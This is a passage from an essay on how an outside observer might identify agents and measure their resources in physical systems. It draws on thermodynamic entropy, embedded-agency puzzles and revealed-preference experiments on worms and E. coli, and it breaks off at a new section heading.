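People often have only a rough description of their resources. Krämer and del Rio represent such a description as the set of states that fit it, and require an operation to work for every state in the set. Suppose the free operations are those that leave a completely random memory completely random, and the currency is blank bits, each set to 0. A bit known to be 0 or known to be 1 can be exchanged for one blank bit, since flipping a 1 is free. But a bit that could be either can't be exchanged for any, because no single free operation turns both 0 and 1 into 0.

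A bit that is 0 with 90% probability also yields no blank bits, because no free operation makes it certainly 0. Yet producing such a bit takes a full blank bit. Free energy gives the same bit a single value of 0.53 bits, because it measures what someone can get on average, while the other two figures require a guaranteed result. For a large collection of such bits, if we accept a small chance of error, the number of blank bits obtained and the number needed both approach 0.53 per bit.

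Krämer and del Rio prefer finding finer currencies to assuming that systems are large. Either way, a resource's value in the currency depends on what somebody knows, just as the work from Szilard's engine does.

### Entropy from what can become what

Lieb and Yngvason derive a single additive number from an ordering of states, without using temperature or heat. They write X ≺ Y, and call Y adiabatically accessible from X, if some device and a weight can change X into Y, with the device returning to its original state and the weight's height the only other lasting change allowed. The process can be violent, such as an explosion in a closed container. *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Lieb and Yngvason, 1997) gives the example of hydrogen in a container with a piston. If someone lets go of the piston, the gas expands. A falling weight can compress it to its old volume,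 but the gas then has more energy than it started with, so it hasn't returned to its original state.

To construct entropy, we choose two reference states, X₀ and X₁, such that X₀ can become X₁ but not the reverse. The entropy of X is the largest share of X₁ that can go into making X when X₀ supplies the rest:

S(X) = sup{λ : ((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X}

Each full tank of gas from the previous section takes 1 kilojoule to warm by one kelvin. Let X₀ be a tank at 225 kelvins and X₁ a tank at 400 kelvins. A tank at 300 kelvins then has an entropy of ½, because an ideal engine can bring half a tank of each to 300 kelvins while raising a weight. With 0.6 of a tank at 400 kelvins and 0.4 at 225, the engine would leave all the gas at about 318 kelvins, and cooling it to 300 would have to leave heat in something else. With the shares reversed, the engine would leave the gas at about 283 kelvins, and a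 falling weight could stir it until it reached 300.

| State of the two tanks | Entropy of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 225 and 400 kelvins | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Both at 300, after using an ideal engine | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Both at 312.5, after touching | 0.57 and 0.57 | 1.14 |

The hot tank's entropy falls in both cases, which couldn't happen if the tank were alone. Among comparable states, only the total entropy determines which joint changes are possible. Lieb and Yngvason find this astonishing because it holds regardless of how the two systems interact. Without additivity, they write, we would have to rewrite the steam tables for every new steam engine.

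The construction uses six axioms:

- Reflexivity: X ≺ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z.
- Consistency: if X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then X and Y together can become X′ and Y′ together.
- Scaling: if X ≺ Y, the same holds for any multiple of both.
- Splitting and recombination: we can divide a system into portions and put them back together without loss.
- Stability: if X can become Y with the help of an arbitrarily small speck of something else, then X ≺ Y.

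It also needs the comparison hypothesis, that X ≺ Y or Y ≺ X for any two states of a system. This must also hold for combinations of scaled portions, such as 0.4 of one tank with 0.6 of another. Lieb and Yngvason prove that the six axioms and the comparison hypothesis hold for these combinations if and only if some additive entropy reproduces the order exactly. This entropy is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

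They consider the six axioms highly plausible and the comparison hypothesis far from obvious. Most of their work goes into deriving it from nine further axioms about matters such as pressure and thermal contact. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* attributes the length of this list partly to their wanting an entropy that is additive, scales with size, and is essentially unique.

### Comparability and completeness

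The formula for entropy closely resembles the usual way of measuring utility. There we choose a worst and a best outcome, and the utility of X is the probability λ for which the agent is indifferent between X and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability λ. Lieb and Yngvason use shares of two substances where utility theory uses the probabilities of two outcomes. The conditions also correspond:

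| Preferences between gambles | Changes between physical states |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Comparison hypothesis |
| Transitivity | Transitivity |
| Independence | Consistency and cancellation |
| Continuity | Stability |

The six axioms imply cancellation, which means that if X and Z together can become Y and Z, then X can become Y without Z.

An agent may leave some options unranked without wasting anything, so it is hard to justify requiring complete preferences. Whether two goods are comparable depends on which processes exist for converting one into the other, and an experimenter can investigate that without asking what anybody wants.

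Splitting and recombination is a stronger assumption for matter than for gambles. A gamble between X and X is just X, but two suns can't combine into one bigger sun with the same properties. Lieb and Yngvason exclude stars for this reason, and also exclude single atoms. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), the usual statistical entropy may be only approximately additive when the parts of a system are correlated.

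If comparability fails, no single number can reproduce the order. Suppose the village has no way to exchange charge for drinking water. Then it can't turn 3 units of charge and 1 barrel of water into 1 unit and 3 barrels, or the reverse, so it needs a separate account for each good. In some resource theories, as Krämer and del Rio note, the complete list of accounts is infinite. We can always pick out a fully ordered set of goods and call it a currency, but it may be exchangeable for only a few of the other goods.

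Our own world has gaps of this kind. Lieb and Yngvason expect entropy to have 92 undetermined zero points, one for each naturally occurring element, because ordinary processes don't turn one element into another. The number falls to two if we allow nuclear processes, and becomes infinite if no process can unmix a mixture. In quantum thermodynamics, certain states can't be obtained using work alone. Krämer and del Rio suggest valuing these states in a second currency, which may or may not be exchangeable for work.

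A bacterium can have plenty of free energy and still be short of phosphorus. No conversion table would show how much energy it should give up for an extra phosphorus atom. An observer would have to infer that rate from the bacterium's choices and to know that both goods matter to it.

### The choice of free operations

In Lieb and Yngvason's order, work is free, since the weight may fall as far as necessary. Entropy therefore measures changes that no amount of work can undo. In another resource theory of thermodynamics, heat at a fixed temperature is free and work is the currency. The physical laws are the same in both, but what is scarce depends on which operations are free. *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* says that its theorems don't depend on its physical definition of accessibility, so anyone may substitute another order that satisfies the axioms.

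If we allow too many kinds of conversion, nothing is scarce. Lieb and Yngvason observe that in ideal mechanics, mechanical means can turn any state into any other, so every state has the same entropy. A simulated world with exact, reversible laws might have the same problem if its observer allowed any manipulation of its exact states. If we allow too few kinds of conversion, most goods can't be compared.

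The device in Lieb and Yngvason's definition suggests a way to choose which conversions to count without mentioning an agent. A program could count A → B whenever some possible arrangement of the surroundings would turn A into B and return to its original state. But a fusion reactor is one such arrangement, so the hydrogen in a glass of water would again count as fuel for bacteria that can't use it. To exclude the right arrangements, the program would first have to identify the bacteria.

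## Thought experiments about agents that are part of the world

Every candidate measuring stick so far has required an observer to pick out the agent at some point. A few simple cases show why this is hard to avoid. Some researchers have tried to get around this requirement by defining the agent and its needs together.

### A battery in a rival's hands

Suppose Ann and Ben want the same tree and each has an electric saw. A charged battery makes Ann more likely to get the tree if she has the battery and less likely if Ben has it, so more charge helps her only when she controls the battery.

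To count only what Ann controls, an observer has to know where Ann is and what she can do. A battery in her shed is no use to her if Ben has the only key. The definition also becomes circular, because the observer wanted to find resources first and then identify agents by how they use those resources.

Wentworth hoped that optimization at a distance would settle what counts as the agent, since an agent's exact boundary matters less from far away. This helps with the boundary between Ann and her saw, but not with the one between Ann and Ben, because a summary that leaves out who holds the battery also leaves out who is likely to get the tree.

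A circular definition can still be useful if an observer can solve for both unknowns at once. The observer could guess a boundary, count the charge inside it, and check whether the system inside uses that charge without waste. However, a long search could find efficient use by chance. In the earlier test with ten offers of water, 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns avoided waste. If an observer draws 1,000 boundaries around things that respond at random, about 11 of them will pass. With twenty offers, only 21 of about a million patterns avoid waste, so the expected number of passes by chance falls to 0.02. Guessing and checking can therefore work for systems that make many decisions, if the observer can recognize the offers.

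Charge can harm Ann even when she controls it, if Ben reacts to it. If he robs whoever has the fullest shed, she may be better off with less charge. The condition "all else equal" excludes this case by holding Ben's behaviour fixed, but in a real world the observer can't assume it will stay fixed.

Ownership is even harder to determine when an agent has copies. Demski and Garrabrant consider two robots that have had the same experiences and run the same code. Depending on where a robot draws the boundary around itself, it might think it controls both robots' actions or only its own. Suppose one robot gives the other a battery and gets nothing back. This looks wasteful if the robots are two agents, but nothing is lost if they are one. Finding that a single set of prices fits both robots' decisions wouldn't show that they are one agent, because strangers who trade in the same market also end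 up with the same prices.

### Tools, skill and the agent's own body

A screwdriver failed as a measuring stick because using it hardly wears it out. One reply is to count hours of use instead. Only one person can use the tool at a time, so hours add up and people can use them up. If a workshop uses an hour on a job worth $10 and so never gets to another worth $30, it has wasted $20.

This works when several jobs compete for the tool. If the screwdriver lies in a drawer all year, an hour of its use has a price of zero, and an observer learns nothing from seeing the owner take it out. That seems right, since the owner gave up nothing by using it.

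Skill is harder to count. The capable person in the first section has a plan but no money or allies, and any measure of what she knows must avoid counting the same information twice. Mutual information avoids this, because someone with two copies of a blueprint has no more information about the machine than someone with one.

But the person doesn't lose the knowledge by using it. If she explains her plan to an investor, she still knows it, though she may no longer be the only one who does. She can use up her time, and perhaps her secrecy. An observer could count hours of her skilled work, as with the screwdriver. But an hour of her work isn't interchangeable with an hour of a plumber's, so the observer has to treat each skill as a separate good, and with a long list of goods he can justify any choice. Her skill is a resource in that it lets her achieve more, but it isn't a good measuring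 stick.

According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), the fundamental condition of embodiment is that an agent's sensors, decision rule and actuators are part of the environment's state. For example, a simulated agent might have to acquire some resource to keep its eyesight, or it might grow or lose limbs.

Animals sometimes give up body tissue to survive, as when a starving animal burns muscle or a lizard drops its tail to escape. Grams of muscle can be added up, and within limits an animal is better off with more of them, so body tissue can serve as a measuring stick for some choices. It fails as a measure when losing it changes what the agent wants. For example, a robot might get energy by dismantling its own circuits, including some that determine its goals. If it gives up three units for water before dismantling them and refuses to give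 up two afterwards, its goals may have changed, and it may not have wasted anything. An observer can check for this by making the same offers before and after similar losses. If the answers don't change, that part of the body can count as a resource.

### What the agent could have done

Under the coherence theorems, a choice is wasteful if a better alternative was available, but a physical record contains only what happened. If a system used three units of a resource to get water, the record doesn't show whether it could have used two. The measuring stick then can't be informative about goals, because giving up a resource reveals a preference only if the system could have kept it.

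Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem from the agent's side. Emmy, their embedded agent, takes only one action. It is therefore unclear what it means for that action to be better than the rest. Suppose she tries to work out the probability of some result B if she takes action A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If she already knows that she won't take A, both numbers on the right are zero and the formula gives no answer.

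Using logic instead of probability can lead to a worse result. In the five-and-ten problem, a program chooses between receiving $5 and receiving $10. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing".

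1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the program has time to find. It will find the proof and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the program didn't take the $10.
3. So a proof of P would make P true. The program can work this out from its own code.
4. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic says that if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P.
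5. Given enough time, the program therefore proves P and takes the $5.

The program gets less money because it has correctly proved something about an action it doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant add that more thinking doesn't correct the error.

Someone who runs a simulated world from outside is in a better position than Emmy because they can stop the simulation, change the program's output to $10, and see that the program gets $10. But they could also make a rock jump, and this wouldn't show that jumping was one of the rock's options, so they need a rule about which changes to allow.

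A sensible rule is to vary the offers without changing the agent. The observer could place copies of the same bacterium at different distances from sugar and see which ones swim towards it. If some do and others don't, a bacterium of this kind can do either. A rock does the same thing every time. A marble also responds to changes in the tilt of its track, but it gives nothing up, so the test of prices would still not apply to it.

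This reply mostly works, because it replaces a question about what the agent could have chosen with a question about what it does in other circumstances. But the observer must know where the bacterium ends in order to copy it without the water around it.

AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of an agent, avoids these difficulties by staying outside the world. As Marcus Hutter defined it, AIXI chooses actions after considering every environment in a very large class defined by computer programs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a dualist, because it believes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing. It also can't fully represent another AIXI, because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that contains one isn't in the class it considers. If an observer modelled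 both Ann and Ben this way, each one's picture of the world would leave out the other.

### Walls that don't last

We can't always locate an agent by looking for a wall, such as a cell membrane, because in some possible worlds no wall can survive every possible arrangement of its surroundings. In *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, Janzing (2010) wanted a theory of control in which the controller is the same kind of physical system as the thing it controls. He called a cellular automaton physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the surroundings would carry out that transformation.

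Janzing didn't know whether physically universal worlds were possible. Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional one in 2014, according to *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015), which adds a one-dimensional version. Conway's Game of Life isn't physically universal, because some of its patterns can never arise from earlier ones, so no arrangement of the surroundings can produce them.

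A physically universal world can't contain a perfect wall, one that would preserve itself and its contents forever, whatever was outside. By definition, some arrangement of the surroundings would turn the region made up of the wall and its contents into something else. Janzing and Wocjan (2017), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and control. If we can control every part of the world from outside, we can't completely protect any part of it. They also point out that any region can be the controller or the thing it controls, so we can put the boundary between the two wherever we like.

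They treat it as a hypothesis that this is true of our own world, and mention authors who doubt it. Even if our world is like this, an agent doesn't need a wall that lasts forever. The argument shows only that some arrangement of the surroundings would break the wall, and that arrangement may be extremely unlikely. A bacterium's membrane, for example, lasts long enough for the bacterium to make many decisions.

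The observer also doesn't need to know the boundary in advance or assume that it stays still. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents an algorithm that labels each small part of a system as internal, external or part of a boundary. The labels can change over time, but no part can go straight from internal to external. The method can follow a travelling wave, whose boundary moves through the material. This seems a good answer to the problem of temporary walls, and it doesn't assume that an agent is present. But it finds waves as well as bacteria, so an observer would have to test which of the objects have goals.

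Janzing and Wocjan also define the cost of an operation as the size of the region around the target that somebody has to set up beforehand. This cost could itself be a measuring stick, since a program could count the region's cells without any information about agents. In Schaeffer's automaton, the cost of carrying out an operation n times grows in proportion to n, much as a monetary cost would. Janzing and Wocjan leave open whether this holds in every physically universal automaton.

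In a world with perfect walls, one set-up can repeat an operation forever. If the set-up takes 500 cells, that is half a cell per repetition over a thousand repetitions, and 0.0005 of a cell over a million. An observer could then learn very little from how often a system performs the operation. The problem of ownership also remains, because this measure counts what somebody must arrange without identifying who gives anything up to arrange it.

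### Agents that their environment computes

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), remove the separation between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and change the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine still runs the code. In the second, the environment runs the code as well. The model then doesn't need to set a limit on the agent's thinking time, because the physics determines how much computing the agent gets.

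Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ its state at time t. The value of a history up to time t − 1 is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum covers every possible next state. Here ρ gives the probabilities with which the environment produces that state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight on time t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those no longer than a fixed number of bits.

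In one example, the agent is a square of cells in the Game of Life. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program might have to detect and avoid them.

The definition gives an exact score to agents that can die, but it doesn't identify them. Someone has to choose the utility function, the initial square and the environment. Once the simulation starts, the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon blur or disappear, and πₜ becomes just the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. In Orseau and Ring's view, only the people who set the initial program make a genuine choice, and they are also part of the environment. Orseau and Ring leave open who the agent is and where its boundary lies.

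One quantity in their theory, the limit on the length of the initial program, does behave like a resource, though they don't present it this way. Raising the limit can't lower the best possible value, because a designer can leave the extra bits unused. Suppose that 100 extra bits would let the heart survive for 3 more steps on average. Each bit is then worth 0.03 steps, and a designer who uses some of them on a worse feature wastes them. But the designer uses these bits only once, before the agent exists, so an observer could use them to measure the designer's goals but not what the agent gives up afterwards.

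*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary more precisely, as the outside cells that an observer must know to predict the agent's cells over a certain number of steps. The boundary therefore depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. In the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours, so a square of 100 cells has a boundary of 44 cells for a prediction one step ahead and 800 cells for ten steps ahead.

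Lewandowski and colleagues also replace the outside utility function with a goal they call interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but it can predict that behaviour from its past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity, which depends on the size of its internal state space, limits its interactivity. Capacity therefore acts as a resource that the agent divides between making its behaviour more complex and predicting it better. This resource is part of the agent's own body, which avoids the problem of the rival's battery. But the modeller still decides which cells belong to the agent, and the measure assumes a goal that most real systems may not have.

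### What a system needs to know to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, value a system's information by how much it helps the system survive. They divide the world into a system and its environment, and measure how well the system stays intact by its viability, which they define as minus its entropy. The value of the information is the difference between the system's viability after a chosen time under normal conditions and its viability after the same time if its correlations with the environment are first scrambled.

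For rocks in fields, scrambling means moving each rock to another field. A year later the rocks are as intact as they would have been, so their information has almost no value. A hurricane uses a lot of free energy, but after an hour over a different patch of warm ocean it is also about as intact as before. But if someone moves birds that store food to other forests, the birds can't find their stores, and many more of them die within a year.

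These comparisons avoid the problem of options because nobody has to say what else the bird could have done. Each bird behaves as it normally would, in a forest that may not match its memory.

The method can also separate useful from useless knowledge. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal knows which, along with 1,000 bits about its surroundings that don't help it survive. Scrambling those 1,000 bits doesn't affect its chance of survival, so only 1 of the 1,001 bits is meaningful, or semantic in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms.

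To put a value on that bit, suppose the animal ends up in one particular state if it eats, and otherwise dies and decays into any of 1,024 equally likely states. With the information it always eats, and its entropy at the end is zero. Without the information it eats half the time, and its entropy is

½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2,048 = 6 bits

One bit of knowledge is therefore worth six bits of viability. Such differences are a problem for information as a measuring stick, but not for viability, which measures what the information is worth to the system. *The Physics of Life* (2025) reports a similar result from a model of a foraging animal. Noise in the animal's senses did not affect its survival up to a threshold, beyond which more noise lowered survival.

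The value of stored information can be positive for things that aren't agents. Suppose half the salt blocks in a collection are intact in dry places, and the other half have dissolved in wet places into any of 1,024 equally likely states. Scrambling puts half of the intact blocks in wet places, where they also dissolve. The entropy of the blocks rises from 6 bits to about 8.3, and this increase counts as value from stored information even though the blocks do nothing to stay dry. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure counts only information a system acquires as it goes along, so it is zero for these blocks. But it would also miss the value of a bird's memory of where it stored food, so an observer needs both measures.

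### Survival as a measuring stick

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend the choice by saying that it applies to any physical system, and that an agent must almost always keep existing to achieve its goals over time. This is a good argument that more viability is better, and it suggests using viability as the measuring stick, although they don't propose this.

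An animal reduces its viability when it takes a risk. In the example with 1,024 states, a 1% chance of death lowers viability by 0.18 bits, and two such risks in a row lower it by 0.34 bits, so the losses from small risks nearly add. A bird that accepts a 1% risk for one meal but refuses a 0.5% risk for another, equally useful meal is probably taking more risk than it needs to. A rival can't take the bird's survival for itself the way it could take a battery.

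One exception is a bee that dies when it stings. It gives up all its viability, so its choice can't show whether it would have given up more. An agent can also keep its entropy low without remaining the same agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros would lose little or no viability. They considered using distance from thermal equilibrium instead, which would make viability a form of free energy. But a system that touches both a hot and a cold body generally has no equilibrium state to measure from, which is also a problem for using free energy in such cases.

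The remaining difficulty is deciding where to divide the system from its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying different divisions and timescales and choosing those that give the most semantic information or the most valuable. They would count a system as an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, but they leave the search to future work.

Choosing the highest total would often give the wrong boundary. If one animal's information is worth 6 bits, a hundred independent animals have information worth 600 bits, so the herd has a higher total than any of its members. The total can't grow forever, because once the system includes the whole world there is no environment left to know about. But the highest total might belong to a large collection of unrelated animals.

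Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, instead identifies the agent with the smallest boundary that achieves the most goal-directed work per unit of information irreversibly processed. He subtracts what would happen if the boundary were passive, so that the agent doesn't get credit for events that would have happened anyway. The preprint also tries to derive gravity from related principles, and its broad claims need independent checking.

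Dividing work by information seems to favor drawing the agent's boundary too narrowly. Suppose an engineer processes 1,000 nats of information before pressing a detonator that processes one, and the explosion clears a tunnel. A boundary around the detonator contains the same work but about a thousandth of the information, so the detonator alone scores higher than the engineer and detonator together. Fagan also has to specify which part of the work serves the goal, which is what an observer would use the measure to find out.

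*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes that no boundary is correct by itself. It argues that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices: the boundary, the variables used to decide what caused an action, the test for pursuing a goal, and the changes in behaviour that count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of our perspective rather than of the system. The objection isn't decisive, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still a useful physical quantity. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has found similar rules for agency.

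Observers can still compare frames by how well they predict behavior. An ant that dies defending its nest gives up everything if the ant is the agent, but if the colony is the agent, the colony gives up only one of perhaps ten thousand workers. An observer could record how many workers the colony risks for different amounts of food and check whether a single exchange rate between workers and food fits the data. If one does, and no consistent rate fits the ants individually, drawing the boundary around the colony better predicts what the ants will do.

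## Experiments on animals, microbes and language models

In most experiments on choice, the experimenter decides in advance which system is the agent and which resource it spends, and tests only whether its choices are consistent. Wentworth claims that the coherence theorems make falsifiable predictions even about a bacterium, and gives *E. coli* as his example. Testing those predictions would require an experiment of this kind. If they failed, we would learn something about the bacterium, the selection that produced it, or the theorems.

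In the AXRP interview, he describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell is so small that its measurements of the surrounding sugar are very noisy, so it keeps a chemical record of whether the level has been rising or falling. It keeps swimming while the level rises, and when the level falls it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their models contain only chemical reactions and feedback loops.

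Swimming towards sugar is weak evidence of a utility function, because almost any preference for sugar would produce it. A stricter test would offer an organism two goods at several exchange rates and look for inconsistent choices.

### Worms that pay by the mouthful

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested the choices of a microscopic roundworm with 302 neurons against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists usually apply to people's purchases.

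Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on each of two days. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday oranges cost $1 and apples cost $2, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $7 on Monday, so if she likes having more fruit, her choice on Monday shows that she prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only $7 on Tuesday, so her choice on Tuesday shows the opposite. If she had swapped the two purchases, she would have had the same fruit and $2 left over.

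GARP rules out such contradictions, both between two choices and along longer chains. By a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if all the purchases on it maximize a single utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

Katzen and colleagues measured the price of a worm's food in pumps, which are contractions of the throat. Each pump swallows about the same volume of liquid, so the price of a bacterium is the number of pumps it takes to swallow one, and doubling the density of bacteria halves it. They clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams, leaving its head free to swing between them. One stream carried *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow more slowly. Electrodes recorded the worm's pumps in each stream for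 12 minutes. The experiment used seven combinations of densities and 203 worms, about half of which had spent the previous day with both foods.

The worms' average choices did not violate GARP. Their choices also depended strongly on the relative density of the two foods. They preferred *Comamonas* when the densities were equal, but used most of their pumps on *Bacillus simplex* when the *Comamonas* was dilute enough.

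The GARP result is weaker than it sounds, since random choices would pass the test with these seven budgets 87% of the time, according to Katzen and colleagues. Random choices pass only 6% of the time with a set of 11 budgets that economists often use with human subjects. Katzen and colleagues did not test worms on those 11 budgets. Instead, they fitted a curve to the worms' average choices on the seven budgets and used it to predict what worms would choose on the other 11. The predicted choices did not violate GARP.

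The shape of the curve guarantees this because, as Katzen and colleagues prove, choices between two foods can't violate GARP if the share of pumps spent on a food never falls when that food becomes relatively cheaper. The shopper broke this rule by spending $6 on oranges when they were expensive and $2 when they were cheap.

But a worm could follow the rule without sensing anything. Suppose it swung its head evenly and always made half of its pumps in each stream. This worm would be like a shopper who always spends $4 on each fruit. She would buy 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday, and 4 oranges and 2 apples on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, more than the $8 she had. Her choices maximize the product of the two amounts, so she would pass with any number of budgets. The real worms didn't behave this way, but we know that from how they responded to price. Their passing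 the GARP test adds little to that evidence.

Each worm also faced only one pair of densities, so the experiment could not test whether an individual worm's choices were consistent. Katzen and colleagues tested averages over groups of 6 to 28 worms, and averaging can hide inconsistency. If 15 worms each made a random share of their pumps on *Comamonas*, the average share would typically be within about 0.07 of one half, much like the share of a worm that swings its head evenly. Averaging can also make consistent individuals look inconsistent, as with the earlier group of traders, whose joint prices depended on their history although each trader was consistent.

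### Pumps, seconds and smells

The experiment doesn't show whether pumps were the right measuring stick. Worms pumped at almost the same rate in both foods, so the share of pumps each food received depended mainly on how long the worms kept their heads in its stream. If Katzen and colleagues had counted seconds instead of pumps, the shares and the result would have been nearly the same. The worms also couldn't save pumps for later, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred to.

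*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* comes closer to showing that eating uses up a resource for worms. Groups of worms in a T-shaped maze chose between bacteria, some of which were harder to swallow. The worms got less food from the harder-to-swallow bacteria for the same amount of pumping, and they left patches of those bacteria more often. But those bacteria also took longer to eat, so we still can't tell whether the worms were saving effort or time.

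A reviewer of Katzen and colleagues' study objected that the worms had no fixed budget, because they pumped different numbers of times and couldn't know when the experiment would end. Katzen and colleagues replied that the worms still faced a trade-off, because a worm can't make the same pump in both streams. They also analysed shares of pumps instead of totals. This seems a reasonable way to compare worms, but it assumes that a worm's preferred mixture doesn't depend on how much it eats.

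The reviewer also suspected that one food produced more of an attractive smell, so the worms might have been following a single smell and not trading one food for another. In reply, Katzen and colleagues point to an experiment in which worms pumped equally fast in whichever food they had grown up on, but more slowly in the other one. They conclude that the two foods differ in kind to a worm, and not only in strength. This reply isn't decisive, because a worm might also slow down whenever a smell is stronger or weaker than it is used to. The worm's choices could be consistent under either explanation, but what it wants would be different.

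Katzen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from GARP what the worms are maximizing, though the data exclude some simple answers. A worm maximizing its food intake would eat only from the denser stream. A worm maximizing its growth rate would do nearly the same. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on *Comamonas* and 0.43 on *Bacillus simplex*, so, on a simple model that multiplies growth rate by density, such a worm would switch completely to *Bacillus simplex* whenever that stream was more than about 1.16 times as dense as the *Comamonas* stream. The worms in the experiment usually ate a mixture. They may benefit from variety, be checking whether the other stream has improved, or be unable to hold their heads still.

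The mixtures fit a utility function that economists often use for consumers:

U = [βq₁^ρ + (1 − β)q₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of the two foods, β is the weight on *Comamonas*, and ρ measures how easily one food can replace the other. Both β and ρ were higher in worms that had spent a day with the two foods. The worms' preferences therefore depend on experience, and an observer who combined the two groups' data without knowing their histories might see contradictions that neither group showed on its own.

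Katzen and colleagues also looked for a record of utility in one of the worm's sensory neurons. The neuron responded when the food changed from better to worse, but its activity didn't match the worm's utility, preference, or any other economic quantity they tried. Their proposed mechanism doesn't need such a record. If the worm cuts short its swings away from the better food, and does so more strongly when the difference is greater, its share of pumps will change with price in the right direction.

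Worms of the same species have sometimes chosen inconsistently in simpler tests. Katzen and colleagues report earlier studies in which worms chose between pairs of attractive smells. The worms' choices were mostly transitive, and adding a third option usually didn't change which of the first two a worm preferred, but there were many exceptions to both findings. These tests didn't vary the amounts on offer, so they lacked the prices that a measuring stick would provide.

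Even for people, a single score may not be a stable measure of a person's rationality, since it might change a lot on a second test. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) studied how reliable the usual measures of economic rationality are, and describe the results as a "sobering picture".

### How much *E. coli* wastes

Researchers have tested for waste in *E. coli*'s metabolism, the network of reactions that turns food into energy and new cell material. A flux is the rate at which material passes through a reaction. Researchers can estimate the fluxes in a living culture by feeding the bacteria sugar that contains heavy carbon atoms and tracing where the atoms go.

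In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz and colleagues (2012) compared 44 sets of measured fluxes in *E. coli* with the fluxes predicted if the cell optimized a single objective, for each of 54 possible objectives. Only five objectives fitted the data under even some of the conditions. They then tried all the pairs and triples of these five, and no pair fitted all the measurements well. The best triple was to maximize the ATP made from the food (ATP is the molecule that carries energy within cells), maximize the amount of new cell material, and minimize the sum of all the fluxes. The last objective represents economical use of the cell's resources, since larger fluxes generally need more enzymes.

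A cell can't do best on all three at once. The combinations where it can't improve on one without doing worse on another form a Pareto surface. With each axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, all 44 measurements were within 0.025 of this surface. Randomly chosen fluxes that obeyed the same chemical constraints were much further away on average.

Part of this closeness arises because Schuetz and colleagues chose, from the ten possible triples of five objectives, the one that best fitted the same 44 measurements. Their results from other bacteria are a better test. Eight other species were also close to the surface, but mutants of *Bacillus subtilis* with strongly altered fluxes were well below it, so having a bacterium's chemistry isn't enough to put an organism close to the surface.

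The result rules out large amounts of waste, but it doesn't show that *E. coli* trades goods at consistent exchange rates. Each culture gives only one point, and an observer can find rates that fit any single point on the surface if the possible combinations form a convex set. The points also moved with the conditions. Cultures with plenty of glucose were in one corner of the surface, while those with a limited supply were spread between high ATP yield and high yield of cell material, depending on how fast they grew. To test for consistent rates, an observer would need to see the same cells make several decisions in which they could trade the same goods.

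Many models of metabolism avoid the choice among objectives by assuming that cells maximize growth. *An objective function exploiting suboptimal solutions in metabolic networks* explains that this assumption relies on growth rate being close to overall fitness, and these models have often predicted growth rates successfully. But Bordel (2013), in *Experimental evidence suggests the existence of evolutionary conserved global operation principles*, found that maximizing the yield of cell material doesn't fit the measured fluxes in yeast or *E. coli*. This agrees with Schuetz and colleagues, who needed two objectives in addition to yield.

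### A fourth good that could have failed

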